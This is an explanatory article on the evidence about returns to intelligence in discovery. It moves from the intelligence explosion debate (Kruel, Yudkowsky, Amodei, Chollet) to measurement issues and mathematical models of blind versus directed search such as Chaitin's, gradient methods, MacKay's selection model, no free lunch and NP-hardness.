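# Evidence on Returns to Intelligence in Discovery

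## Where the question comes from and what its terms mean

Returns to intelligence in discovery are the extra discoveries a searcher makes by becoming more intelligent while other inputs, such as time, money and equipment, stay the same. Evidence about them comes from economics, evolutionary biology, the history of science and computer science. Much of the recent interest comes from arguments about artificial intelligence. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at intellectual work could design a still better machine, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The argument works only if greater intelligence leads to a great deal of further discovery, and Good took that for granted.

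In November 2011, Alexander Kruel, writing as XiXiDu, posted *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* (Kruel, 2011) on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and the risks of AI. He complained that people who feared such an explosion treated intelligence as a black box, a cornucopia of novelty. The post makes two claims that are easy to confuse.

### Kruel's two claims

Evolutionary discovery, meaning variation without foresight followed by keeping whatever works, is wasteful, but it produced eyes and brains. Kruel asked what evidence there is that goal-directed experiment is much better once the resources needed for intelligence are counted. More intelligence takes computation to run and time to find. A perfectly rational agent might do better to pursue its goals with the intelligence it already has, or to spend its resources on something else, such as better sensors.

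In the other claim, Kruel compared intelligence to a searchlight for "unknown unknowns", Donald Rumsfeld's phrase for things we do not know that we do not know. A brighter light reaches farther, but the next discovery may also be farther away than the last one was. For an intelligence explosion, the light's reach would have to grow faster than the distance to the next discovery, and Kruel saw no reason to assume that.

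Arithmetic makes the second claim more exact. Suppose each discovery multiplies the reach of the light by *a* and the distance to the next discovery by *b*, and the wait for a discovery is the distance divided by the reach. Each wait is then *b*/*a* times the one before. If *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 1.2, every wait is a fifth shorter than the last, and discovery explodes because even an endless series of waits adds up to only five times the first. If the two numbers are swapped, every wait is 25 percent longer than the last, so discovery keeps slowing down but never stops. Neither Kruel nor the people he was criticizing offered a measurement of either number.

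Either claim could be true without the other. Goal-directed search could be a thousand times more efficient than evolution even if discoveries were spaced ever farther apart. Discoveries could also be evenly spaced, but thinking could still require too many resources.

Kruel accepted that intelligence has advantages over evolution when it sets out to improve on an evolved design. It is goal-oriented and can plan ahead, experiment directly and copy solutions that others have found. It can also cross fitness gaps, which means reaching a good design whose half-built stages would be useless. Natural selection rarely does this, because each step has to be useful in itself. But Kruel thought these advantages did not extend to what matters most, finding something genuinely new, because there both processes rely on "dumb luck". On this view, Einstein was lucky to be born when earlier discoveries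 had laid the groundwork for his own. Kruel even suggested that noise in human brains might help by distracting people from the path that the evidence supports.

Kruel also appealed to nature's achievements, including flight and altruism. He judged that machines had never clearly surpassed birds and insects at flight, and he took altruism as a sign that intelligence "isn't many levels above evolution". The altruism example is weak because it shows that evolution can arrive at a surprising design, but not how many generations of failures came first, which is what Kruel had asked.

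### The replies

The comments under the post contain most of the objections people still make. Several readers rejected the idea that innovation is luck. One argued that much of it is engineering, done by carefully analyzing known physical laws, and that luck matters mainly in foundational steps such as the acceptance of the scientific method. Another pointed out that innovation is more common where there are more scientists, cleverer scientists and more hours spent on research. A third called the post "fake ignorance", arguing that humans are doing well and that returns seem to accelerate at least up to the level of a smart human.

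The reader who complained of fake ignorance also gave the example of an algorithm that needs a one-kilowatt computer and improves efficiency by 5 percent. It would use far more power than it saved on a robot vacuum cleaner, which draws a few watts, but would save far more than it used in a power station. So whether the benefits of intelligence outweigh the resources it uses depends on the size of what it controls, and there may be no single answer to Kruel's first question.

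Other readers criticized Kruel's list of advantages. One wrote that animals also experiment, have learned by trial and error for hundreds of millions of years, and imitate each other. If so, two of the five items do not separate intelligence from evolution. Someone replied that a cat shut in a box with a trick latch learns to get out, but its escape times fall slowly over many attempts, without the sudden drop one would expect if it had understood the latch. On this account, only a few species, including great apes and crows, experiment systematically. Kruel's list mostly holds up after this exchange, but it now describes differences of degree.

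A longer dispute concerned whether intelligence is useful by definition. One commenter defined it as the ability to acquire, organize and apply information, and concluded that more of it must help any agent. An opponent answered that it also has drawbacks, and that only a few tens of species have evolved much of it, which suggests that the benefits rarely outweigh them. The first commenter objected that evolution selects for reproduction, not for intelligence, and added that a better artificial mind, however expensive to design, can be copied indefinitely. The objection about selection is sound and greatly weakens the evidence from species. Copying spreads the design cost over many users, but it doesn't reduce the work needed to make the next discovery.

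Another reply, in Kruel's favor, drew on complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need. On this view, some of the problems involved in designing better hardware and software may be intractable in general. One part of the post is now out of date. Kruel asked why no learning algorithm had taught itself chess from the rules alone, and a later commenter could answer that one now had.

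### Intelligence, discovery and cost

Part of the disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) cite work by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who found that definitions of intelligence across the cognitive sciences converge on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. If intelligence means this, more of it helps by definition, so there is little left to investigate.

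In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who expected an intelligence explosion, adds a condition of efficiency. He defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which means hitting a narrow target in a large space of possibilities, in many different fields, without using much computation. Natural selection also hits narrow targets in many fields, but Yudkowsky sets human engineering apart because it is faster and needs less computation. A commenter on Kruel's post had made a similar point about the digits of pi. Patience is enough to calculate the ten-billionth digit eventually, but it takes intelligence to work out how to get it in a minute on a desktop computer.

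The most practical definition of intelligence for weighing evidence is the ability to solve many kinds of problem with few trials and few observations, because trials and observations can be counted. This definition does not settle Kruel's first claim, because a searcher that needs few trials may use so many resources thinking between them that it uses no fewer overall. It does not settle the second claim either, because the problems may get harder faster than the searcher improves.

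A discovery is a piece of knowledge or a working design that nobody had before. The definition includes designs so that evolution can count as making discoveries. In goal-directed search, the searcher chooses each trial using a model of what is likely to work, while in evolutionary discovery the trials are unguided. Real research usually mixes the two. For example, a chemist might use a model to pick a promising molecule and then test random variants of it. In these terms, Kruel's claim about luck is that the most important discoveries lie where no available model gives any guidance. Kruel did not check the historical record to see how often this happens.

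The cost of discovery is the number of trials, or the amount of time, energy, money, or computation, that a searcher uses per discovery. Computer scientists count computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The result of a comparison can depend on the unit, so a comparison that doesn't state its unit is of little use. For example, a drug company that simulates a million compounds to choose ten to synthesize has cut its laboratory trials and increased its computation, and it may or may not have saved money.

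### Four shapes of return

Even if greater intelligence leads to more discoveries, each further increase may add more or fewer than the last. The invented figures below show how many discoveries a team makes in ten years at different levels of intelligence, with its staff, budget and equipment unchanged.

| Returns | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | 10 | 40 | 90 | 160 | 100,000 |
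| Constant | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 1,000 |
| Diminishing, no ceiling | 10 | 14.1 | 17.3 | 20 | 100 |
| Bounded | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.8 | just under 20 |

With increasing returns, each step up in intelligence adds more than the step before. With constant returns, every step adds the same amount. With diminishing returns, each step adds less, but the total can still grow without limit; in the third row, it follows the square root of the level. Bounded returns also diminish, but the total approaches a ceiling, which is 20 in this case.

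People often say "diminishing" when they mean "bounded", and the bottom two rows show why the two are easy to confuse. The bounded team is ahead up to level 3, so someone who saw only those levels couldn't tell that it could never make 20 discoveries while the other team could go on to make 100. Kruel's searchlight, taken literally, gives diminishing returns without a ceiling. Even a ceiling may not reassure someone worried about AI, because, as one commenter told Kruel, a cap on intelligence removes the danger only if it is near the human level.

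Intelligence also has no natural unit. If we relabel level 4 as level 2 and level 9 as level 3, the square-root row shows constant returns. A claim of diminishing returns therefore means little unless we specify how intelligence is measured, whether by test scores, computing power or years of evolution. A ceiling, however, remains under any relabeling, because stretching the scale cannot raise a total above 20.

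### Smarter searchers and more searchers

A laboratory can grow by hiring someone abler or by hiring a second person as able as the first. Only the gain from hiring someone abler measures returns to intelligence. In the comments under Kruel's post, an argument about the number of scientists mixed up the two. One commenter held that progress speeds up as scientists multiply. Another answered that some large universities now employ more scientists than existed at any time in the 19th century, yet ideas as big as evolution or Maxwell's equations do not keep arriving. That reply concerns research productivity, the rate of progress divided by research effort. The cause could be that the easy discoveries have already been made, which would also hinder a smarter scientist, but it could equally be that large groups coordinate badly, which would not hinder a smarter scientist.

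Yudkowsky leans towards the coordination story and illustrates it with a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played "The World" over the internet. More than fifty thousand people took part at least once and about five thousand voted on a typical move, with four young chess stars coordinating them. The team played far above the level of its best individual members, but Kasparov still won after 62 moves and four months. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people can share what they know only through speech and argument, whereas machines could copy an entire skill from one to another. This is a single game, and Kasparov was apparently reading the team's discussions while he played, which Yudkowsky concedes weakens the evidence substantially.

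Speed is a third, separate factor, since a faster mind has more thoughts in a day without any of them being better. AI systems tend to combine all three, so it takes some care to work out how much of an AI system's discovery is due to intelligence and how much to thousands of copies running overnight.

### How the question was restated

In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky turned Good's thesis into a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence an AI gains when it uses its intelligence to improve its own hardware and algorithms. He borrows a quantity from nuclear physics, the multiplication factor *k*, which is the average number of new neutrons each neutron in a reactor produces. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1.

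If *k* is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". For example, if *w* units of work yield an improvement of only log₁₀(*w*), a million units give an improvement of 6, and adding those 6 units to the work raises the improvement only to about 6.000003. If *k* is slightly above 1, the result is steady "combustion", much like the growth of the world economy. If *k* is well above 1 and reinvestment is quick, the result is the explosion that Yudkowsky expected.

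This question is narrower than the one about discovery. An AI could be very good at finding new medicines but poor at redesigning itself. Returns in medicine would then be high while *k* stayed below 1. Kruel's post switches between the two questions without marking the change, as do many of the replies.

Yudkowsky also answers the argument from luck. He argues that unknown possibilities may be good or bad, but a rational agent seeks out the good ones and leaves the rest alone, so our ignorance of them should raise our estimate of what a smarter agent could do. This is less decisive than it sounds, because natural selection also keeps lucky finds and discards unlucky ones. To benefit more from luck than natural selection does, an intelligent searcher has to be better at guessing where lucky finds are likely or at recognizing them early, and Kruel doubted that it would be. Yudkowsky admits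 that an appeal to unknown returns looks impossible to refute, and he considers this a fault in the argument.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes studying the "marginal returns to intelligence" the way economists study returns to labor or land. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, more pilots do not help much. The planes are then the bottleneck. In science, a bottleneck is an input that intelligence cannot replace and that therefore sets the pace, and a slow experiment can be one. For each task, Amodei asks how much being smarter helps and over what period.

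Amodei, like Kruel, expects decreasing returns, but for a different reason. Kruel thought that discoveries lie farther and farther apart, whereas Amodei thinks that even a nearby discovery may be delayed by slow steps such as waiting for cells to grow. The difference matters in practice because some bottlenecks can be removed. A clever enough biologist may find a way to replace a slow animal experiment with a quick one in a dish, and Amodei thinks that intelligence will get around many of its bottlenecks in this way, given time. If Kruel is right, more time and better equipment will still bring discoveries, but they will take more and more effort.

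## What would show that returns to intelligence are bounded

Unlike Kruel and Amodei, who expect returns to intelligence to diminish, François Chollet argues that intelligence itself has a ceiling close to the human level. Chollet is the AI researcher who designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that require working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. In a March 2026 post, quoted by Towell in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he wrote that people wrongly think of intelligence as something like height, which can always increase. He called it "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" and compared improving it to making a ball rounder, where more polishing makes hardly any difference once the ball is almost a perfect sphere.

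The ratio goes back to Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. The ratio compares the difficulty of generalizing to a task against the built-in assumptions and experience the learner brings. *chollet general intelligence test*, a set of notes on the paper, explains that if two systems do a task equally well, the one that started with less knowledge counts as more intelligent. Suppose the best possible learner needs ten examples to master some task. A learner that needs 1,000 could save 990, but one that needs 12 could save only two. Chollet thinks smart humans are more like the second learner.

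An upper bound on this ratio would limit what anyone can discover from a fixed amount of experience. It would not limit total knowledge, because even a perfect learner keeps learning as long as new experience arrives.

Chollet granted that individual smart people have not quite reached the limit, and that machines will have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. But he counted these advantages as separate from intelligence, and he thought people could mostly get them from external tools.

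His earlier argument against an intelligence explosion was different. According to the summary of his 2017 essay quoted in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, the current bottleneck is our environment, not our brain. If so, greater intelligence could help once the environment improved, which it couldn't do if intelligence is already at its limit, like a ball that can't be made any rounder.

The economist Noah Smith thinks Chollet may be right about individual minds. A year earlier, Smith had suggested that people might already be near the theoretical maximum at a few things, such as finding patterns in sparse data. That would explain why the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman at mathematics but gives ordinary advice about where to have lunch. Smith still expects machines to raise productivity a great deal, because companies can copy them and because machines can learn the small tricks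 that a firm's employees know but have never written down. Machines might also exploit what Smith calls "cloud laws", regularities too diffuse for any person to grasp or explain. Smith admits this is speculative, but if there are many such laws, Chollet would be wrong that groups of people with good tools can keep up with machines.

### The case for a distant limit

Towell accepts that people learn from few examples about as well as possible, but denies that this makes human intelligence close to optimal in general. Towell is right that, by the No Free Lunch theorem, no algorithm is best on every possible problem, so a mind can be near its limit only for some set of problems. But the theorem weights all possible problems equally, and almost all of them contain no pattern that anyone could learn. We therefore can't use it to estimate how much better than humans a mind could be at the problems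 we care about.

Towell's argument about working memory is better. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can still think about only a few at a time and may miss a pattern that depends on all of them together. Towell's example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, a problem that biologists with supercomputers had failed to solve for decades. AlphaFold is good evidence against Chollet's view that tools make up for a small working memory. It is weaker evidence about learning from few examples, since it trained on a large archive of structures that laboratories had already determined.

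Towell also mentions, in Chollet's favor, that people score about 85 percent on ARC and AI systems score much lower. That comparison was already out of date, because in December 2024 ARC Prize, which runs the tests, reported that a preview of OpenAI's o3 model had scored 87.5 percent on the original puzzles, though it used a very large amount of computation.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet's 2017 essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). He argued that someone in 1517 who was shown the design of an air conditioner could not tell that it would cool a house, because they would not know how temperature depends on pressure. This shows how much was left to discover in 1517. But human brains have hardly changed since then, so the example is mainly evidence about accumulated knowledge, and only indirectly about what a better brain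 could do.

Biology also makes a nearby limit on speed or memory unlikely. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit through a birth canal, and neither constraint applies to a data center. It would be a coincidence if evolution had stopped just below the physical limit. This argument is less convincing against Chollet, because learning efficiency might reach its maximum on modest hardware.

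Whether returns are bounded may also vary by field. In *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, Davidmanheim (2025) suspects that the domain determines whether a superintelligence is bounded, like a chess program whose moves experts can still follow, or grows beyond all understanding.

### Five reasons for a plateau

In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor by drawing out a neutron-absorbing rod a little at a time. After each pull, the neutron level rose and then leveled off. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the level would keep climbing. It did, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down. Yudkowsky uses this story to show that Fermi could make the prediction only because he understood the atoms, since the earlier readings had all leveled off.

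Discovery can level off for at least five reasons, and only the last of them below is a limit on intelligence itself.

Results may plateau because the measure has a top score. Nobody can get more than 100 percent on an exam, so scores bunch together near the top even when abilities differ. Someone who gets each step of an argument right 99 percent of the time can chain about 10 steps before the risk of a mistake exceeds 10 percent. At 99.9 percent, they can chain about 105, but their exam score barely rises. A measure with no maximum, such as the length of the longest task completed, would test for this. If the more able searchers pull ahead again on that measure, the exam's top score caused the plateau.

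Progress may be limited by a scarce input other than intelligence. Ten chemists who share one slow instrument will publish at the pace of the instrument, however clever they are. If adding a second instrument lets the better chemists pull ahead of the others, the instrument was the bottleneck. Money can also be the scarce input. The essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026) describes the airspeed record as a series of plateaus, each ended by a new kind of engine. It attributes the current plateau, at about 3,500 kilometers per hour, to a lack of economic or regulatory will to develop the next kind.

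One possible explanation for falling research productivity is that the easy problems have run out. If so, even a searcher of constant ability will slow down over the years. Giving more and less able searchers the same unsolved problems at the same time would test whether intelligence still helps. If the more able searchers solve more, it does, even though everyone is making slower progress than their predecessors.

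The data may not contain the answer. If two diseases look identical on an X-ray, even the best radiologist can only guess between them, but a biopsy might tell them apart. If better analysis of the existing observations has failed to improve performance, the test is to add a new kind of observation and see whether performance jumps. Smith points out that extra information can also become extremely hard to get in chaotic systems, where small errors grow quickly. If an error doubles every day, forecasting ten days further ahead with the same accuracy takes measurements 1,024 times as precise.

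Finally, returns to intelligence may be bounded because someone has already found the best possible strategy. The clearest sign would be a proof that no strategy can do much better. For example, any method of sorting 1,000 items by comparing two at a time must sometimes make at least 8,530 comparisons. Merge sort, which John von Neumann devised in 1945, never needs more than 8,977, so no intelligence can cut that worst case by more than about 5 percent. But the limit holds only for methods that compare pairs. If the items are whole numbers, a program can sort them by their digits without comparing any two. A proof of optimality applies only to the kinds of method it covers, and a clever searcher may find another kind.

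Where there is no proof of a limit, the next best evidence is that searchers of very different designs, some with far more computing power, all stop improving at the same level. This is weaker than a proof because they might all miss the same better solutions.

A scarce instrument or an uninformative X-ray can limit a team as strictly as an optimal strategy can, as long as everything else stays fixed. But buying another instrument or ordering a biopsy changes that limit.

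### Why a narrow range of data cannot settle it

Even if we rule out the other causes, diminishing and bounded returns are hard to tell apart over a short range, and measurement error makes it harder. For example, if *x* is a searcher's ability on some agreed scale, discoveries might follow either 10·log₂(1 + *x*), which has no ceiling, or 40·(1 − e^(−*x*/4)), which never reaches 40.

| Ability *x* | No ceiling | Ceiling at 40 |
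|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 20 | 21.1 |
| 7 | 30 | 33.0 |
| 15 | 40 | 39.1 |
| 31 | 50 | 40.0 |
| 63 | 60 | 40.0 |

Up to *x* = 15, the two curves stay within about three units of each other. If our counts of discoveries are uncertain by three or four units, we can't tell which curve is right. At *x* = 63 the gap is 20 units, which would be easy to detect. If all the people we can study lie between 1 and 15, more data about them will help only if it is much more precise.

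No finite set of observations can rule out every ceiling. A count of 50 discoveries, for example, refutes a ceiling at 40 but not one at 1,000. Anyone who claims that returns are bounded therefore has to say roughly where the bound is for the claim to be testable.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Unlike accuracy, the time horizon has no maximum. METR found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then flattens, to the time horizons of the 15 leading models. The curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, and its slowdown began in June 2025. This comparison is biased toward the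 S-curve, because Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimize this error, whereas METR had fitted the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the data alone could not rule out either shape.

According to *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the next model released departed from their curve. That is evidence against the ceiling they estimated, but not against a higher one. Both fits plot progress against release dates, and companies spent much more on computation over those years, so neither curve isolates returns to intelligence.

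### Tests for each side

Cost complicates the question. The December 2026 essay *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* quotes OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman as writing that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, each step up in intelligence might take ten times the resources of the one before, and it would have to bring ten times the benefit to be equally good value. Altman believes that the benefits do grow that fast. The essay objects that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in equal steps. Measuring how many discoveries a given amount of money or computation produces would avoid this objection. It wouldn't measure returns to intelligence directly, but it would answer the practical question of whether the spending is worthwhile.

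Yudkowsky proposed in 2013 that each side write down its curve and say which historical observations would refute it. The following tests are a rougher version of that idea.

Evidence for bounded returns:

- a proof that the best known strategy is within a stated distance of the best possible one
- very different searchers, some much abler than others, that get the same result from the same data and equipment on a measure with no top score
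- new data, equipment and problems that help everyone, without letting the abler searchers pull ahead

Evidence against bounded returns, at least near the human level:

- an abler searcher that solves problems on which experts had been stuck, using only data and equipment that the experts already had
- a gap between the best searchers and the merely good ones that stays as wide, or widens, at the top of the measured range
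- a result above a ceiling that someone had named in advance
- an abler searcher that finds a way around a bottleneck

Rules for counting cost:

- Searchers should have equal budgets in a stated unit, or the comparison should give each one's cost per discovery. A win with a thousand times the computation may show only what computation can buy.
- A rising cost per discovery is a sign of diminishing returns, or of harder problems. It does not show that there is a ceiling.
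- If intelligence raises the number of discoveries but costs more than they are worth, its returns may be unbounded and still not worth paying for.

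## Mathematical models of blind and directed search

Mathematicians can prove how many trials a search takes if the problem is simple enough. Gregory Chaitin's *To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity* (2010) does this for a toy version of evolution in which the organisms are computer programs. Each program prints one whole number, and a bigger number means a fitter program. There is only one organism at a time, and a random mutant replaces it only if the mutant prints a bigger number.

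Naming big numbers can take unlimited ingenuity. The Busy Beaver number BB(*N*) is the largest number that a program of at most *N* bits can print. It grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so the organisms in Chaitin's model can always improve. Chaitin credits an organism that reaches BB(*N*) with gaining *N* bits of "creativity", and he counts the mutations tried along the way.

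### Three ways to gain *N* bits

The mutations are programs too, which take the old organism as input and output a new one. A mutation *n* bits long has probability 2^(−*n*), the same as a particular sequence of *n* coin tosses.

Exhaustive search does not build on earlier progress. A mutation that replaces the current organism with the best *N*-bit program, written from scratch, takes about *N* bits to specify, so it occurs about once in 2^*N* tries. Each additional bit doubles the expected search time.

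A designer can do far better by using Ω, the probability that a program written by tossing coins eventually stops. The first *N* binary digits of Ω are enough to find a number about as big as BB(*N*), so the designer only has to find those digits. The *k*-th mutation adds 1/2^*k* to the current estimate of Ω. If the new estimate is still too low, the organism prints a bigger number than before. If it is too high, the organism runs forever and the designer returns to the previous estimate.

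Suppose Ω began 0.1011 in binary. Adding 1/2 gives 0.1, which the designer keeps. Adding 1/4 gives 0.11, which is too high, so the designer goes back to 0.1. Adding 1/8 gives 0.101, and adding 1/16 to that gives 0.1011. Each mutation settles one digit, so *N* mutations settle the first *N* digits.

In random evolution the same mutations come up by chance, in any order, mixed with many others. The *k*-th mutation is short because, apart from a fixed routine, it only has to specify the number *k*, so the wait for it is roughly proportional to *k*. Mutations that arrive in the wrong order waste time but do no harm, so waiting for all of them in the right order takes roughly *N*² tries.

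| Bits gained | Exhaustive search | Random evolution | Chosen mutations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 100 | 10 |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 900 | 30 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 10,000 | 100 |

*On Quantum Effects in a Theory of Biological Evolution* (Martin-Delgado, 2011) puts random evolution between *N*² and *N*³ mutations, or 900 to 27,000 for *N* = 30 bits. These figures leave out constants and a logarithmic factor, so they show how fast the number of mutations grows with *N* and are not exact counts.

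At 30 bits, building on what already works reduces the search by a factor of about a million, and foresight reduces it by a further factor of 30. But keeping what works was not enough. In Chaitin's earlier model the organism also kept its improvements, but mutations changed only a few neighboring bits, and he could prove nothing better than the exponential result. He attributes most of the improvement to the later model's richer mutations. A mutation that can run an organism, work out its estimate of Ω and raise that estimate is already sophisticated, and the model supplies it, so random evolution doesn't have to find it.

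### What Chaitin did not prove

No computer can determine in general whether a program will ever stop, so Chaitin adds an "oracle", an imaginary device that can. The process needs it to compare organisms and to discard mutations that never finish running. Chaitin calls the second use questionable.

He also points out that nobody has proved random evolution to be slower than design, and he lists this as an open problem. His *N*² is only an upper limit on the time random evolution needs, so the true factor might be smaller than 30. Even a perfect designer needs about one trial per digit of Ω, because the digits contain no pattern that would let anyone predict some of them from the others, so each answer from the oracle settles at most one.

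Chaitin could not extend this result to a harder contest in which programs name infinite ordinals, the numbers that come after all the finite ones. He could prove only the exponential result there, and he suspected that random evolution might fail to accumulate progress at all.

Chaitin counts only mutations, which is the most serious gap for Kruel's question about resource use. He does not count the designer's thinking or the time needed to run the programs, some of which take longer than any computable function of their length. The theorems compare numbers of trials, so they do not show whether the designer would also use less energy or computation.

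### The cost of not knowing which way is downhill

Chaitin's designer learns only whether each change worked, but in many real problems a designer can learn more. An engineer with a formula for the drag on a wing can find, in a single calculation, how drag responds to a small change in each of the wing's measurements. These slopes form the gradient, and changing the measurements in the opposite direction reduces drag fastest. An engineer with only a wind tunnel has to change the shape and measure the drag again.

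A commenter on *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* called evolution "a really stupid algorithm", arguing that it is usually much faster to put a problem in a form where one can calculate slopes and then follow them.

In 2015, John Duchi, Michael Jordan, Martin Wainwright and Andre Wibisono calculated how much gradients speed up the search for the minimum of a bowl-shaped function of *d* variables when measurements are noisy. After *T* steps, a method that uses gradients has an error proportional to 1/√*T*. A method that uses only the function's values at pairs of points has an error proportional to √(*d*/*T*), so it needs about *d* times as many steps to reach the same error. They also proved that no method restricted to function values can improve on this second rate by more than a constant factor or, in some cases, a logarithmic one.

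The factor of *d* appears in a simple case, where the function is the squared distance from an unknown best point. The gradient points directly away from that point, so one move of the right length in the opposite direction reaches it. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the direction of the best point, so even a move of the ideal length along it removes on average only 1/*d* of the remaining squared distance. With 1,000 variables, cutting the distance to a tenth takes about 4,600 such moves. A searcher that can only keep or reject random changes, as evolution does, needs about 11,000 trials even if the changes are always the ideal size.

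Computing a gradient from a formula takes only a few times as much computation as evaluating the function once, however many variables there are, so the gradient saves computation as well as trials. This saving disappears if there is no formula. A chemist who wants to know how a reaction responds to 1,000 separate adjustments has to run about 1,000 experiments. The theorem therefore measures the benefit of having a good model of the problem, and an intelligent searcher without one doesn't get that benefit.

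The gap between random and directed search also narrows in two cases. If only ten of the 1,000 variables affect the result, random changes to the other 990 do no harm, so random search is slowed by only ten dimensions instead of 1,000. On a landscape with many valleys, following the gradient leads to the bottom of the nearest valley, which may be a poor one, while a large random jump sometimes lands in a better valley.

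### How much selection can learn

Evolution partly compensates for its blindness by testing many individuals at once. In the 2003 textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, the physicist David MacKay calculated how much information a population can gain through selection in each generation. In MacKay's model, a genome has *G* bits, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good bits. Each generation, the population doubles and the fitter half survives.

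If offspring differ from their parents only by mutation, the species gains about one bit per generation. More mutation would give selection more variety, but once most of the bits are good, most mutations do harm. Sex creates variety without this damage. Shuffling the parents' genes makes some children much better and others much worse, while the average stays the same. The spread and the gain from keeping the better half are both proportional to √*G*.

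A sexual species with a genome of a million bits, half of them good at the start, gains roughly 300 good bits in the first generation and reaches the best genome after about 2,500 generations. An asexual species with the same starting genome takes on the order of a million generations to reach it.

Sex saves a great deal of time by testing in parallel, but it reduces the number of trials much less. The population must contain at least about √*G* individuals, or good bits die out by chance. With 1,000 survivors and 2,000 offspring per generation, 2,500 generations take 5 million trials. A single lineage that flips one random bit at a time and keeps every improvement needs about 14 million.

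A directed searcher could do better on the same problem by flipping each bit once, in order, which takes a million trials. Changing many bits together, much as one can find counterfeit coins by weighing them in overlapping groups, reduces this to about 100,000. No plan can take fewer than about 50,000, because the searcher has a million bits to learn and each reading of fitness, with only 1,000,001 possible values, gives at most 20 bits of information. The group method therefore needs about 140 times fewer trials than the single lineage, and no searcher, however intelligent, could improve on it by more than another factor of about two. But the method works only because the searcher knows in advance that the bits contribute separately to fitness, whereas in real genomes the effect of one gene often depends on others.

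### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 and Towell used against Chollet, seems to eliminate all these advantages. According to the theorem, any two search methods that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well after any number of trials, when performance is averaged with equal weight over every possible way of assigning values to a finite set of candidate solutions.

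Suppose three boxes each hold a 0 or a 1, which makes eight possible arrangements, and a searcher wants to find a 1. Whatever rule the searcher follows, the first box opened holds a 1 in four of the eight arrangements, and opening two boxes is enough in six. If the values never decrease from left to right, only four arrangements remain: 000, 001, 011 and 111. Opening the right-hand box first succeeds in three of these, compared with one for the left-hand box.

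Real problems are more like the second case. Similar wings have similar drag, and similar molecules often have similar effects, so the average over all possible problems is a poor guide to real ones. The theorem does imply that any advantage of directed search has to come from a fit between the searcher's assumptions and the problem. Natural selection also relies on such a fit, since it works only because offspring usually resemble their parents in fitness. If Kruel's unknown unknowns had no pattern at all, neither intelligence nor evolution would be of any use in finding them.

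Hernández-Orozco, Kiani and Zenil (2017) used a computable version of Chaitin's model in *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution*. They evolved grids of zeros and ones toward a target grid, with fitness given by the number of matching cells. In one version, every mutation within a fixed number of changes was equally likely. In another, mutations that produced simpler grids were more likely. TheS second version reached structured targets in fewer mutations, but its bias toward simplicity would hinder the search if fitness rewarded randomness. They did not count the computing time needed to work out which mutations produced simpler grids, although this step took the most computation, so the total computing time may not have fallen.

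### Problems that may be hard for any searcher

The commenter on Kruel's post who drew on complexity theory gave two examples. Designing circuits involves versions of the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of points. Managing a computer's memory involves coloring the points of a network so that no two linked points share a color. Both problems are NP-hard, which means they are at least as hard as any problem in NP. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, or time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Most researchers believe that NP is different from P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, but nobody has proved it.

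The commenter argued that if they differ in a strong enough sense, an AI that redesigns its own hardware and software could soon meet diminishing returns. Suppose the best method for a problem with *n* variables takes 2^*n* steps. A computer a thousand times faster can then handle only ten more variables in the same time. This argument is relevant to the claim that discoveries get harder to reach. It does not support Kruel's claim that directed search has little advantage over evolution, because evolution would face the same limit as engineers.

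The commenter acknowledged weak points in the argument. Complexity classes describe how running time grows with problem size, so even a hard problem may be manageable in practice if the constants are small enough. Typical cases may also be much easier than the worst ones, and the cases engineers meet may have regularities that an algorithm can use. Another reader replied that hardware and software had been improving quickly.

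Typical cases of a problem can be much easier than the worst case. In 2006 a team including the mathematician William Cook proved which route was shortest through 85,900 points in a problem from chip manufacturing, even though the number of possible routes has hundreds of thousands of digits. Another example is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. According to lecture notes from MIT, programs often solve SAT very efficiently in practice, but some real instances still take exponential time. In an interview quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, the MIT computer scientist Ryan Williams calls SAT an engine for verification, the work of checking that a design behaves as intended. Engineers also often don't need the best possible circuit and can accept a slightly worse one.

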